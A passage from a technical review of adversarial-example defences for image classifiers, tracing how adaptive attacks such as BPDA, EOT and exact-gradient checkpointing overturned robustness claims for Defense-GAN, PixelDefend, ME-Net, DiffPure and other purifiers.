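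Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network. Its generator G turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image, and learns to do so by competing with a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. Defense-GAN looks for the generator output closest to the input,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x\rVert_2^2,$$

and gives the classifier G(z*) in place of x. The search usually took 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points. In white-box tests on MNIST, accuracy stayed between 92% and 99%.

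*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017; published at CVPR 2018) describes the fourth defence. The team first trained an ordinary denoising network to match the clean picture pixel by pixel. Against ImageNet attacks that changed each pixel by at most 16 levels, the denoiser removed over 60% of the pixel error, but accuracy stayed at about 14%. The classifier amplified the remaining error from layer to layer until it was nearly as harmful as the original attack.

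Liao and colleagues therefore trained the denoiser to match the classifier's internal response to the clean picture. If x̂ is the denoised image and f_l(x) is the output of a late layer of the classifier, the loss is

$$L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\rVert_1.$$

At a budget of 4 levels, this kept accuracy at 75%, compared with 76% on clean images. A version of the denoiser won a 2017 defence competition against 106 other teams, who had prepared their attacks without access to it.

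### Why a long search looked safe

MagNet's autoencoders and the guided denoiser are ordinary networks, so an attacker can compute a gradient through them in a single pass. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN instead run a search for every input. To differentiate through that search, the attacker has to unroll it, treating each step as another layer of one very deep network.

For Defense-GAN with a single starting point and a step size η, each step is

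$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,\nabla_z \lVert G(z_t) - x\rVert_2^2.$$

Write J_t for the derivative of z_t with respect to the input x. Differentiating the step gives

$$J_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,J_t + 2\eta\,G'(z_t)^{\top},$$

where H_t contains the second derivatives of the squared distance with respect to z, and G′ contains the generator's first derivatives. Every later step multiplies an early step's contribution by another factor of I − ηH. Where the distance curves gently upwards, these factors shrink the contribution, and where it curves downwards, they enlarge it.

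Samangouei and colleagues saw this difficulty as protection, writing that the loop made Defense-GAN resilient to gradient attacks and that a longer loop made it more resilient. Under a one-step white-box attack, one classifier's accuracy rose from 94.7% with 25 search steps to 98.8% with 200.

Song and colleagues likewise gave three reasons for thinking that adversarial examples for the whole PixelDefend system were hard to find. First, they attacked an unrolled version for about ten hours on 100 images, and the attack failed on all of them because the gradients vanished and it returned the original images. Second, gradient methods also failed to find images with a higher likelihood under PixelCNN, which suggested that an attacker would have trouble too. Third, the classifier and PixelCNN were trained separately, so a change that fooled one would probably not work on the other. They also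 promised to release their code and invited others to attack it.

An attack that returns its input unchanged has not tested the defence. The Defense-GAN results also contained a warning sign, because a one-step attack did more damage to all four MNIST classifiers when the attacker had less information. With full access and a budget of 0.3 per pixel, the attack left the first classifier with 98.8% accuracy. The same kind of attack, computed on a substitute network the attacker had trained using 150 images and queries to the target, left it with 91% to 93%. As another sign, Athalye and colleagues pointed out that an attack with no limit on the perturbation had caused errors on only 30% of images for the most vulnerable model and under 5% for the strongest.

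### Re-testing MagNet and the guided denoiser

The guided denoiser was the easiest to break. It didn't mask gradients, and Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. With perturbations of up to 4/255 on ImageNet, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label every time. This confirmed the earlier result of Uesato and colleagues, who had attacked the same denoiser with perturbations half as large.

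Liao and colleagues had attacked only the classifier, and they acknowledged in a footnote that these "white-box" attacks were oblivious in the sense defined by Carlini and Wagner. Athalye and Carlini replied that this category existed only to study an extremely weak attacker, which many published defences already withstood. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the white-box claim in its description of the denoiser.

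MagNet took more work to attack, because it was claimed to be secure only against an attacker without the autoencoders' weights. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, kept to that condition by training 32 autoencoders of their own. They then searched for images that got past all 32 and produced a chosen wrong label. Their detectors rejected 1% of clean images, where MagNet's rejected 0.1%. This stricter threshold left a margin for differences between their detectors and MagNet's.

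The examples then fooled the real MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Examples built to fool 32 autoencoders usually worked on the rest too, although MagNet's random choice of autoencoder had relied on examples for one seldom working on another. MagNet did make the attack somewhat harder, raising the average length of the perturbation from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner had not tuned their attack, however, and expected tuning to reduce these figures.

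Even an attacker unaware of MagNet can get past it by measuring perturbation size differently. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) built examples for the undefended classifier while limiting the sum of the absolute pixel changes. These examples easily bypassed MagNet on both datasets.

### Re-testing PixelDefend

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid the unrolled search, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from the claimed 46% to 9%. Song and colleagues had reported up to 70% for PixelDefend combined with adversarial training, but Athalye and colleagues found that the combination was no more robust than a strong form of adversarial training alone.

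Uesato and colleagues reached almost the same figure by a different method. They attacked the full system with SPSA, which needs no gradient, and cut accuracy from 75% to 10% at the same budget. Their starting figure differs because they rebuilt the defence and used a one-step attack on the bare classifier as their baseline. Both teams used modified versions of PixelDefend, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but it is unlikely that two different attacks would both succeed because of a quirk in one implementation. Uesato and colleagues also warned that each attack took a lot of computation, since every trial image had to be purified, and that a longer attack might find more failures.

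They also undermined another of the original reasons for confidence by showing that gradient descent could find more probable images when they described the pixel probabilities with smooth curves instead of 256 separate values.

### Reparameterisation and Defense-GAN's 55%

For Defense-GAN, Athalye and colleagues first considered an ideal version whose search always finds the closest generator output. If the attacker submits an image that the generator can produce exactly, this ideal search returns it unchanged. The attacker can therefore use reparameterisation, with the generator G as h, and search over z:

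$$\min_z\; \lVert G(z) - x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z)).$$

The first term keeps the new image close to the original x. The second is small when the classifier misclassifies G(z), and c sets the balance between them. The problem no longer includes the defence's search, so the gradient passes through the generator only once.

The attack succeeded on every image, in under a minute each. The perturbations needed were less than 1.5 times as large as those that fooled the undefended classifier, so even a perfect Defense-GAN would offer very little protection.

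The real Defense-GAN resisted these examples because its search is inaccurate. Given G(z), the search often settles on a somewhat different generator output, which the classifier may label correctly. The search is inaccurate enough that, in the original tests, using one starting point instead of ten reduced accuracy on clean digits from 98% to 70%. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real system with BPDA and reduced its accuracy only to 55%.

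That figure measured how well one attack coped with an inaccurate search. It gave no reason to think that the remaining 55% of digits were safe, and Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in the 2019 version of *The Robust Manifold Defense*, showed that nearly all of them were not. They treated the search error as random noise and looked for a z whose image the classifier would get wrong even after small random changes:

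$$\max_z\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\,\mathcal{L}\left(f\left(G(z) + \sigma\,\tfrac{\tau}{\lVert\tau\rVert_2}\right), y\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{784}\lVert G(z) - x\rVert_2 \le 0.0051.$$

Here τ is a random direction, σ is the length of the added noise, and 784 is the number of pixels in an MNIST image. The attack averages over 100 random directions at each step, which is EOT applied to the defence's search error. It reduced accuracy to 3% on the full MNIST test set, at the same budget that had previously left accuracy at 55%.

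Athalye and colleagues ran Defense-GAN with 20,000 search steps instead of the original 200. The shorter search varies more from run to run, so Jalal and colleagues tried several larger values of σ for each image. Accuracy under the original settings fell to 5%.

These tests allowed a perturbation of length 4.0, a generous budget given that the bare classifier failed at an average of 1.45, so the results don't exclude some robustness to smaller changes. But they contradict the original claim, because the one-step attack could change every pixel by 0.3, which gives a length of up to 8.4.

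Researchers have since used the attack to test other purifiers. In *MAD-VAE* (2020), all versions of the new purifier unexpectedly did worse against it than Defense-VAE, the simpler model they extended.

### Natural-looking adversarial examples

The attack on the ideal Defense-GAN also refutes the off-manifold argument in the form a defence can use, because the adversarial digits lay exactly on the set of images that Defense-GAN treats as natural. Projecting them onto that set would therefore leave them unchanged.

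Uesato and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a PixelCNN. They set a probability threshold that flagged 1% of clean CIFAR-10 images and detected 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples at 8/255. They then changed the attack to seek both a wrong label and a high PixelCNN probability. The threshold detected none of the new examples, to which the PixelCNN assigned higher probabilities than to the original images. This result also counters the argument that separately trained models would be hard to fool at the same time.

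A generator or a PixelCNN only approximates the set of natural images, so a better model might exclude these examples. Later purifiers are based on the same idea but use diffusion models, which are much better generators. But a better model of images doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes on natural ones, which an attacker can still exploit. Meng and Chen define an adversarial example as an image outside the natural set and count errors inside it as ordinary test errors, so their adversarial examples are off the manifold by definition.

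The guided denoiser also suggests that a defence can work without restoring the original image. Liao and colleagues found that its output differed more from the clean picture, pixel by pixel, than the attacked image did. It had learned to add changes that pushed the classifier back towards the right answer. Carlini and Wagner found that cleaning could instead help the attacker. Their attack on APE-GAN, a similar defence that uses a trained generator to clean images in one pass, made the cleaning step increase the average distance from the original from 4.3 to 5.8.

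## Defences that had been tested with adaptive attacks and still failed, 2020 to 2022

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) put the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen defences recently presented at leading conferences and circumvented all of them with well-known techniques. They concluded that the problem was how researchers designed their tests, since the tools for better tests already existed.

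Tramèr and colleagues chose each of the thirteen defences to illustrate a different idea, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. But they reported on every defence they had initially selected, and the developers of twelve of them confirmed the findings.

### Building the simplest attack that could work

Tramèr and colleagues began each case by looking in the paper and source code for reasons the defence might fail. They tested each one experimentally, chose a loss function and a way to optimise it, and revised both after each failed attempt. They started with something close to plain gradient descent on the whole system and added complexity only when that failed, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack isn't working.

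Tramèr and colleagues found several reasons why the original attacks had been too weak. Some developers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The team suspected that earlier attack papers were partly responsible, because they usually described only the final attack and left out the failed attempts.

Other attacks optimised the wrong loss function. One defence had a separate detector for each class and rejected an image unless the detector for the predicted class accepted it. After fooling the classifier, the developers' attack raised the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors, even if that detector belonged to a class the classifier had not predicted. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. This one was not, because the attack could reach a very high loss and still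 produce a rejected image. They instead targeted one wrong class at a time, for both the classifier and the detector, and accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

Some attacks stopped too early. One defence, which combined several networks, had been tested with ten PGD steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeated runs and a different kind of attack brought it to 0%.

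Three of the thirteen defences clean or otherwise transform the input before classifying it. Some of their developers had tested them much more carefully than others.

### The sparse Fourier defence: no adaptive test

*Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) considers an attacker who can change only a few pixels, but each by any amount. This limit on the number of changed pixels is called an ℓ0 perturbation budget.

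Like JPEG, the defence relies on the fact that a few wave patterns capture most of a small natural picture. A single altered pixel, by contrast, contains a little of almost every pattern. The defence separates the picture from the attack by estimating them in alternation. Let y be the attacked image and F the transform that turns pixels into wave strengths, and let top_k keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero. Each round computes

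$$\hat{x}^{[i+1]} = \mathrm{top}_k\left(F(y - e^{[i]})\right), \qquad e^{[i+1]} = \mathrm{top}_t\left(y - F^{-1}\hat{x}^{[i]}\right).$$

The first formula subtracts the estimated attack e and keeps the k strongest waves. The second subtracts the estimated picture and treats the t largest differences as the attacker's changes. After the last round, the defence rebuilds the picture from its waves and passes it to a classifier trained on pictures simplified in the same way.

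Bafna and colleagues proved that this approximately recovers the k strongest waves of the original picture, whatever method the attacker uses. The proof requires t to be at most some constant times n/k, where n is the number of pixels. For MNIST digits with k = 40, n/k is about 20, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant, and the experiments went up to 55 changed pixels. The theorem bounds the error in the recovered picture but doesn't guarantee that the classifier will label it correctly.

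On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, an attack by Carlini and Wagner reduced accuracy from 87.8% to 0%, and cleaning restored it to 85.7%. The 85.7% is recovered accuracy, because the attack did not account for the cleaning step. The defence also received the number of pixels the attacker had changed in each picture. Bafna and colleagues recognised that someone might design an attack around their algorithm, but wrote that it was unclear how, "as our defense is non-differentiable".

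Tramèr and colleagues found that the cleaning step was differentiable. F only computes weighted sums, and top_k preserves small changes in the entries it keeps, whereas rounding usually removes them. Tramèr's team rewrote the cleaning step in software that computes gradients automatically, then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on the cleaning step and classifier together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended classifier, so the defence gave no measurable protection.

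Bafna and colleagues had also reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker changed 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues doubted this figure before their attack, because Jacobsen and colleagues had found in 2019 that changing 25 pixels was enough to make people read a digit differently.

### Mixup inference: averaging at the wrong point

Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, did test their defence with an adaptive attack. Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of training pictures and their labels in the same proportions, so that the network's output changes roughly linearly between them. Pang and colleagues also blended pictures at test time. Their defence mixes the input x with a random clean picture x_s,

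$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,x_s,$$

and averages the network's predictions over several choices of x_s. In the main version, x_s comes from a class other than the one that the network predicts for x.

With λ = 0.6, blending reduces a perturbation of 8/255 to 4.8/255. It also weakens the original image by the same factor, so blending wouldn't help if the network responded linearly. Pang and colleagues argued that an adversarial perturbation has a non-linear effect that works only near the image it was made for, and that blending moves the input far from that image. This is a reasonable argument that blending protects against perturbations made for x alone, but an attacker who knows about the blending can look for a perturbation that works on the blended images.

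One defence combined blending with an adversarially trained network that by itself kept 42.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Blending raised this to 63.3% against an oblivious attacker, and the adaptive attack lowered it only to about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues took the small difference as a sign that the adaptive attack was not working properly. In the code, the attack created several perturbations separately and then averaged them.

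If raising a pixel increases the loss by 3 with one blended picture and reduces it by 1 with another, two separate attacks could change the pixel by +8 and −8, which cancel out. Averaging the gradients at every step, as EOT does, would change the pixel by +8.

Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD through the whole blending procedure, averaging over as many blended images as the defence used. After 50 steps, accuracy was 43.9%, about the same as without blending, and they expected a longer attack to lower it further. Blending also reduced clean accuracy from 89.7% to 84.2%.

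### ME-Net: a thorough test with a noisy gradient

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested their defence, ME-Net, more thoroughly. It deletes random pixels and estimates them from the rest, treating the picture as a low-rank matrix, which is a sum of a few simple patterns, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row. With only one pattern, all rows are multiples of one another, so if one row is 10, 20 and the next is 30 followed by a gap, the missing value must be 60. In most CIFAR-10 pictures, fewer than five patterns account for 90% of the sum of the squared pixel values.

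If X is the input and Ω the set of pixels that were not deleted, the main version of ME-Net looks for the matrix that solves

$$\min_{\hat{M}}\; \lVert \hat{M}\rVert_* \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{M}_{ij} \approx X_{ij}\ \text{ for } (i,j)\in\Omega.$$

The nuclear norm, ‖M̂‖*, adds up the strengths of the patterns, so minimising it favours matrices built from few patterns. A faster version, USVT, discards the weak patterns. Yang and colleagues hoped that deleting pixels would destroy the fine structure of the attack and that the reconstruction would keep the picture's overall structure. They trained the network on ten reconstructions of each training picture.

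*ME-Net: Towards Effective Adversarial Robustness with Matrix Estimation* took account of how earlier cleaning steps had failed and tested its defence against 1,000 steps of BPDA. ME-Net kept 40.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while a reimplementation of total variation minimisation kept 0.4% after 100 steps. With adversarial training, ME-Net kept 52.8%, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone.

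Yang and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically for ME-Net. One computed a perturbation for the reconstructed image and added it to the original, which left 41.5% accuracy without adversarial training and 62.5% with it. The other confined the perturbation to the image's strongest patterns, which left 64.9% and 74.7% respectively. Both attacks reduced accuracy less than ordinary BPDA had, but Yang and colleagues took the results as evidence of robustness.

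None of these attacks averaged the gradient over different random deletions at each step. Tramèr and colleagues did so with 40 deletions per step, using BPDA for the cleaning:

| Version of ME-Net | Accuracy under BPDA | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| USVT, ordinary training | 35% | 15% |
| USVT, adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Nuclear norm, ordinary training | 40.8% (original paper) | 13% |

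The same network keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suggested this was because ME-Net's adversarial training used the weaker attack without averaging.

The original test had also appeared to converge, with accuracy falling from 41.6% to just 40.8% between 100 and 1,000 steps. This showed only that more steps of the same attack wouldn't help.

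When Tramèr and colleagues removed the cleaning step and attacked only the classifier, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged and reconstructed images seems to have made the classifier itself slightly robust, which would explain most of the 13% to 15% accuracy left after the best attack.

### Nine defences that optimise at test time

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN searched for a cleaner version of each input, and by 2022 researchers had proposed many other defences that run an optimisation at test time. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. In that title, "adaptive" describes the defence, which adjusts itself to each input. Seven of the nine change the input before classification, and the other two, SODEF and closed-loop control, change the network's internal computation.

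The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where the budget is 2/255. The last column compares how long the same classifier takes to classify an image with and without the defence.

| Defence and what it does | Reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF: adds a layer that solves a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
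| HD: raises the loss summed over all labels | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary: raises confidence in the current label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| AID-purifier: makes the input look clean to a detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive purification: makes altered copies of the input match | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ATLD+: takes one step towards a "clean" verdict | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
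| Self-supervised purification: makes predictions on two altered copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Closed-loop control: corrects the network's internal values | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| ADP: adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The original paper on closed-loop control claimed about 50% but didn't supply its trained model, so the reported figure comes from a reproduction by Croce and colleagues.

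### Comparing the defence with its own classifier

Croce and colleagues recommend checking that the defended system is more robust than the same classifier without the defence. Otherwise, the defence may get credit for robustness that the classifier already had. HD, for example, scored 61.0%, far above ME-Net's 13%, but its classifier scored 63.0% alone. Five of the nine defences used a classifier that was already robust, and none of them made it more robust. Some of the differences are too small to show that a defence did harm, but the gains reported in the original papers had disappeared.

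The other four defences made their classifiers more robust, but those classifiers had little or no robustness to begin with. ADP made the largest gain, but its classifier was still much less robust than good adversarially trained networks and took 176 times the usual computing time.

The comparison can also make a defence look better than it is if the classifier is poor. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, AID-purifier raised accuracy at 12/255 from 10.5% to 29.1%, though a longer attack reduced this to 25.0%. Croce and colleagues pointed out that ordinary adversarial training can produce a classifier with over 40% accuracy, so training the classifier better would have improved accuracy more than adding the purifier did.

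The comparison can start with a transfer attack, which takes little compute. The evaluator makes adversarial examples for the classifier alone and submits them to the defended system. This measures recovered accuracy, but several developers had measured even that incorrectly. They had used AutoAttack, which by default returns the original image if it finds no successful perturbation or if the classifier was already wrong. With a robust classifier, more than half of the supposedly attacked images may therefore be clean.

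SODEF had 60.9% accuracy on AutoAttack's output transferred from the classifier, apparently better than the classifier's own 53.9%. Croce and colleagues instead kept the perturbation that raised the loss most for each image, even if it had not fooled the classifier. Some of these fooled the defended system, and its accuracy fell to 52.2%.

The extra computing time also slows evaluation, because an attack that runs the defence at every step takes correspondingly longer, which tempts evaluators to stop early. Croce and colleagues suggest that heavy computation could become an advantage if a defence required even more of it from attackers than from defenders. They ask researchers to report any gain in robustness together with the extra computation it requires.

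### What makes an adaptive attack adequate

An attack can be weak even when its designer knows how the defence works. If it does no better than an attack that ignores the defence, the designer has not found a useful way to exploit that knowledge. AID-purifier's original evaluation included an attack designed to fool the classifier and the detector at the same time, which was no more effective than attacking the classifier alone. Croce and colleagues used BPDA on the full system and reduced accuracy to 43.8%, compared with 56.0% for a transfer attack.

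Attacks should compute gradients through the defence itself wherever possible. ADP's original evaluation used BPDA with the identity function, although every step of the defence was differentiable. Croce and colleagues computed gradients through the purification, averaged them over 200 random runs at each attack step, and more than halved the accuracy with only ten attack steps. An approximation can still work if it suits the defence. Against self-supervised purification, which changes the image repeatedly, they averaged the gradients at the intermediate and final images, and accuracy fell to 3.7%.

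An evaluator should also try attacks that use different signals. The anti-adversary defence makes the classifier more confident in whatever label it already predicts, which almost never changes the label. This makes the loss nearly flat, so attacks that use gradients or confidence scores work poorly. Under an attack that used only the predicted label, accuracy was 66.6% with and without the defence.

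The developers had also tried a label-only attack, but it lowered even the undefended classifier's accuracy only from 88.0% to 86.0%. An attack that barely harms an undefended classifier can't reveal much about a defended one, so it makes sense to try the attack on the undefended classifier before using it on the full system.

No fixed list of attacks can establish that a defence is robust. Tramèr and colleagues describe an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem": for any particular attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Evaluators therefore need to explain why their attack suits the defence and why they think the remaining accuracy is real. Tramèr and colleagues did this for the defence with a detector for each class. They reduced one version to 11% accuracy, but another, which classified images using only the detectors, kept 37%. They thought further large reductions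 unlikely because the design was simple and showed no sign of gradient masking, and because doubling the number of PGD steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

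## DiffPure: how better gradients lowered the measured robustness of diffusion purification

ADP, one of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested, adds noise to the input and then removes it with a generative model. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which does the same with a diffusion model, a much better image generator. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, about five percentage points more than the best adversarially trained network of the same size without extra training data. Unlike most earlier developers of purifiers, Nie, Guo and colleagues attacked their defence with gradients computed through all of it. Within about a year, other researchers had reduced its accuracy to below 50%, mainly by computing those gradients more accurately.

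### Adding noise and removing it

During training, a diffusion model receives natural images mixed with varying amounts of random noise and learns to predict the noise. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Nie and colleagues start partway through this process, from a noisy version of the input. They mix the attacked image xₐ with random noise z,

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;z,$$

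where time t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost nothing but noise) and α(t) falls from 1 towards 0. They then run the reverse process from t* back to 0. Each step removes some of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise. An ordinary classifier labels the result, x̂(0).

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues chose t* = 0.1, which takes 100 reverse steps. With the usual noise schedule, α(0.1) is about 0.9, so the pixel values are multiplied by about 0.95 and the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually work with pixel values between −1 and 1, where a change of 8/255 becomes 0.063, so the noise is typically about five times as large as the attack's maximum change to each value.

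But noise differs in sign from pixel to pixel and largely cancels out, while an attacker can choose changes that all push in the same direction. Although the noise hides the attack in any single pixel, the attack shifts a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, with weights of equal size, about ten times as far as the noise typically does.

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of noisy clean images and noisy attacked images grow more alike as t increases. This is a reason to choose a large t*, but the proof doesn't show how alike they are by t* = 0.1. A second result gives a reason to choose a small one. If δ is the attacker's perturbation, then with high probability

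$$\lVert \hat{x}(0) - x\rVert \;\le\; \lVert\delta\rVert + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1} + C_2\,\gamma(t^*),$$

where γ grows with t* and C₁ and C₂ are constants. More noise allows the purified image to end up further from the original. However, the bound is never smaller than ‖δ‖, the distance between the attacked image and the original, so it doesn't show that purification removes any of the attack.

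The experiments showed the same trade-off. As t* rose, clean accuracy fell steadily, while measured robust accuracy rose and then fell. Under a BPDA attack, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 increased robust accuracy from 77.4% to 81.4% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%.

### Why the gradient is expensive and BPDA is no substitute

Each reverse step runs a network with tens of layers, so 100 steps form a chain of thousands of layers. To compute gradients, ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every layer, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could backpropagate through at most 20 steps on a processor with 40 gigabytes of memory.

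Many developers of purifiers avoided the computation needed to backpropagate through the purifier by using BPDA, with the identity function replacing the purifier in the backward pass. This attack barely works against DiffPure. Lee and Kim measured 81.45% accuracy under BPDA, and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* reports 80.39%.

The identity approximates JPEG well because JPEG's output follows its input closely enough for the rounding errors to cancel over many pixels. A diffusion purifier's output also resembles its input, but the purifier keeps the coarse structure and regenerates much of the fine detail. It can therefore respond far more weakly to fine patterns than to coarse ones. The identity ignores this difference, and averaging over many pixels doesn't correct the resulting systematic error.

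Suppose the purifier passes on coarse patterns at full strength but fine ones at only 5%. At some pixel, the classifier's gradient is +3 from a fine pattern and −1 from a coarse one. An attacker who replaces the purifier with the identity when computing gradients gets a total of 3 − 1 = +2 and raises the pixel. The correct total is 0.05 × 3 − 1 = −0.85, so the attacker should lower it. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) similarly argue in *DiffBreak* that the purifier's noise easily masks abrupt changes to individual pixels, while smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels survive better.

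BPDA can also fail against purifiers that don't use diffusion. Lee and Kim found that DISCO, a learned denoiser, had 47.18% accuracy under BPDA but 0% when they computed gradients through the denoiser.

### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to save memory. The method treats the reverse process as a stochastic differential equation, which describes a quantity that changes continuously under random influences. A related equation describes how the gradient changes over that process. A numerical solver starts from the purified image and solves both equations back to x(t*), recomputing the intermediate images instead of storing them, so memory use stays constant however many steps the defence takes.

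The gradient is exact only if the solver is exact, and a real solver takes finite steps. For example, if a value shrinks at a rate equal to its own size and the solver uses steps of 0.1, each forward step multiplies the value by 0.9. Each backward step estimates the change from the smaller value, so it multiplies by only 1.1. One step in each direction gives 0.99 instead of 1, and 100 steps in each direction recover only 37% of the starting value. If the images drift like this, the solver computes the network's derivatives at images that the defence never produced.

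Lee and Kim measured the effect of the adjoint method directly on SODEF, a defence small enough for ordinary backpropagation. Under AutoAttack, SODEF's accuracy was 57.76% with adjoint gradients and 49.28% with exact ones. The classifier without SODEF scored 53.69%, so SODEF lowered accuracy under attack, although the adjoint gradients had made it appear to raise it.

### A shorter process as a stand-in

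A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. Lee and Kim therefore attacked DiffPure through a surrogate process with so few steps that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The attacker might use 10 steps instead of 100, then test the finished adversarial example on the full defence. Unlike BPDA, which replaces the defence only on the backward pass, this attack uses the surrogate on the forward pass too. This works because the surrogate is also a diffusion purifier and responds to the input in much the same way.

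Under PGD with 20 random draws per attack step, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. This is the best evidence that the adjoint gradients inflated the measured robustness, because the defence, the classifier and the type of attack stayed the same.

Better gradients can also reverse a design decision. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, steers the reverse process so that the result stays similar to the input. Lee and Kim tested it without this guidance and with two measures of similarity:

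| Guidance in GDMP | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| squared pixel error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The version using structural similarity was by far the least robust, but a developer who relied on BPDA would have chosen it because it improved clean accuracy by six points with almost no apparent loss of robustness.

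### Exact gradients by checkpointing

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, described a way to backpropagate through the full process in segments. It is a form of gradient checkpointing, an established technique that saves memory by repeating some of the computation. The attacker

1. runs the whole defence forwards and stores only the image after each step, along with the random numbers;
2. returns to the last step, runs it again from its stored starting image, and this time keeps the network's intermediate results;
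3. uses them to carry the gradient back across this one step, then deletes them and moves on to the step before.

If the reverse process turns x_t into x_{t−1}, each repetition computes

$$\nabla_{x_t} L = \left(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_{t-1}} L.$$

The attacker multiplies the gradient at x(t*) by √α(t*) to account for the initial mixing with noise. The result is the same as ordinary backpropagation would give, apart from rounding.

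Storing 100 CIFAR-10 images takes about 307,000 numbers, or a little over a megabyte. The main drawback of checkpointing is that every step must be run twice. The MEFA team tested it on a purifier that can take 1,500 steps to clean an image and uses an energy-based model, which scores how natural each image is. Memory use stayed constant and the running time about doubled, whereas ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps. Attacks using exact gradients reduced this purifier's accuracy to 7.84%, compared with 44.14% under BPDA.

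Kang and colleagues also changed the loss. They worried that gradients from the classifier would vanish on the way back through thousands of layers, so they added a term at intermediate steps:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{dev}}, \qquad L_{\text{dev}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[w(t)\,d(x_t, x'_t)\right].$$

Here x_t is the image with noise added up to time t, and x′_t is the image at the same noise level during the reverse process. The distance between them is d, and w(t) is a weight. Raising L_dev pushes the reconstruction away from the input, and its gradient is backpropagated along a shorter path.

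Kang and colleagues' DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%, but it is doubtful how much of the drop was due to checkpointing. Kassis and colleagues and the MEFA team report that DiffAttack used adjoint gradients against DiffPure, and used segment-wise checkpointing only against purifiers built on discrete-time diffusion models. When Kassis and colleagues gave both attacks corrected gradients, DiffAttack's extra loss did not make it more effective against DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under a majority vote.

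### Comparing the estimates

The following tests all used DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In each test, the finished adversarial examples were scored on a single random run of the defence. APGD, in the last row, is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically and is part of AutoAttack.

| Source | Gradients | Attack | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
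| Nie and colleagues | adjoint | AutoAttack, 20 draws per step | 512 | 70.64% |
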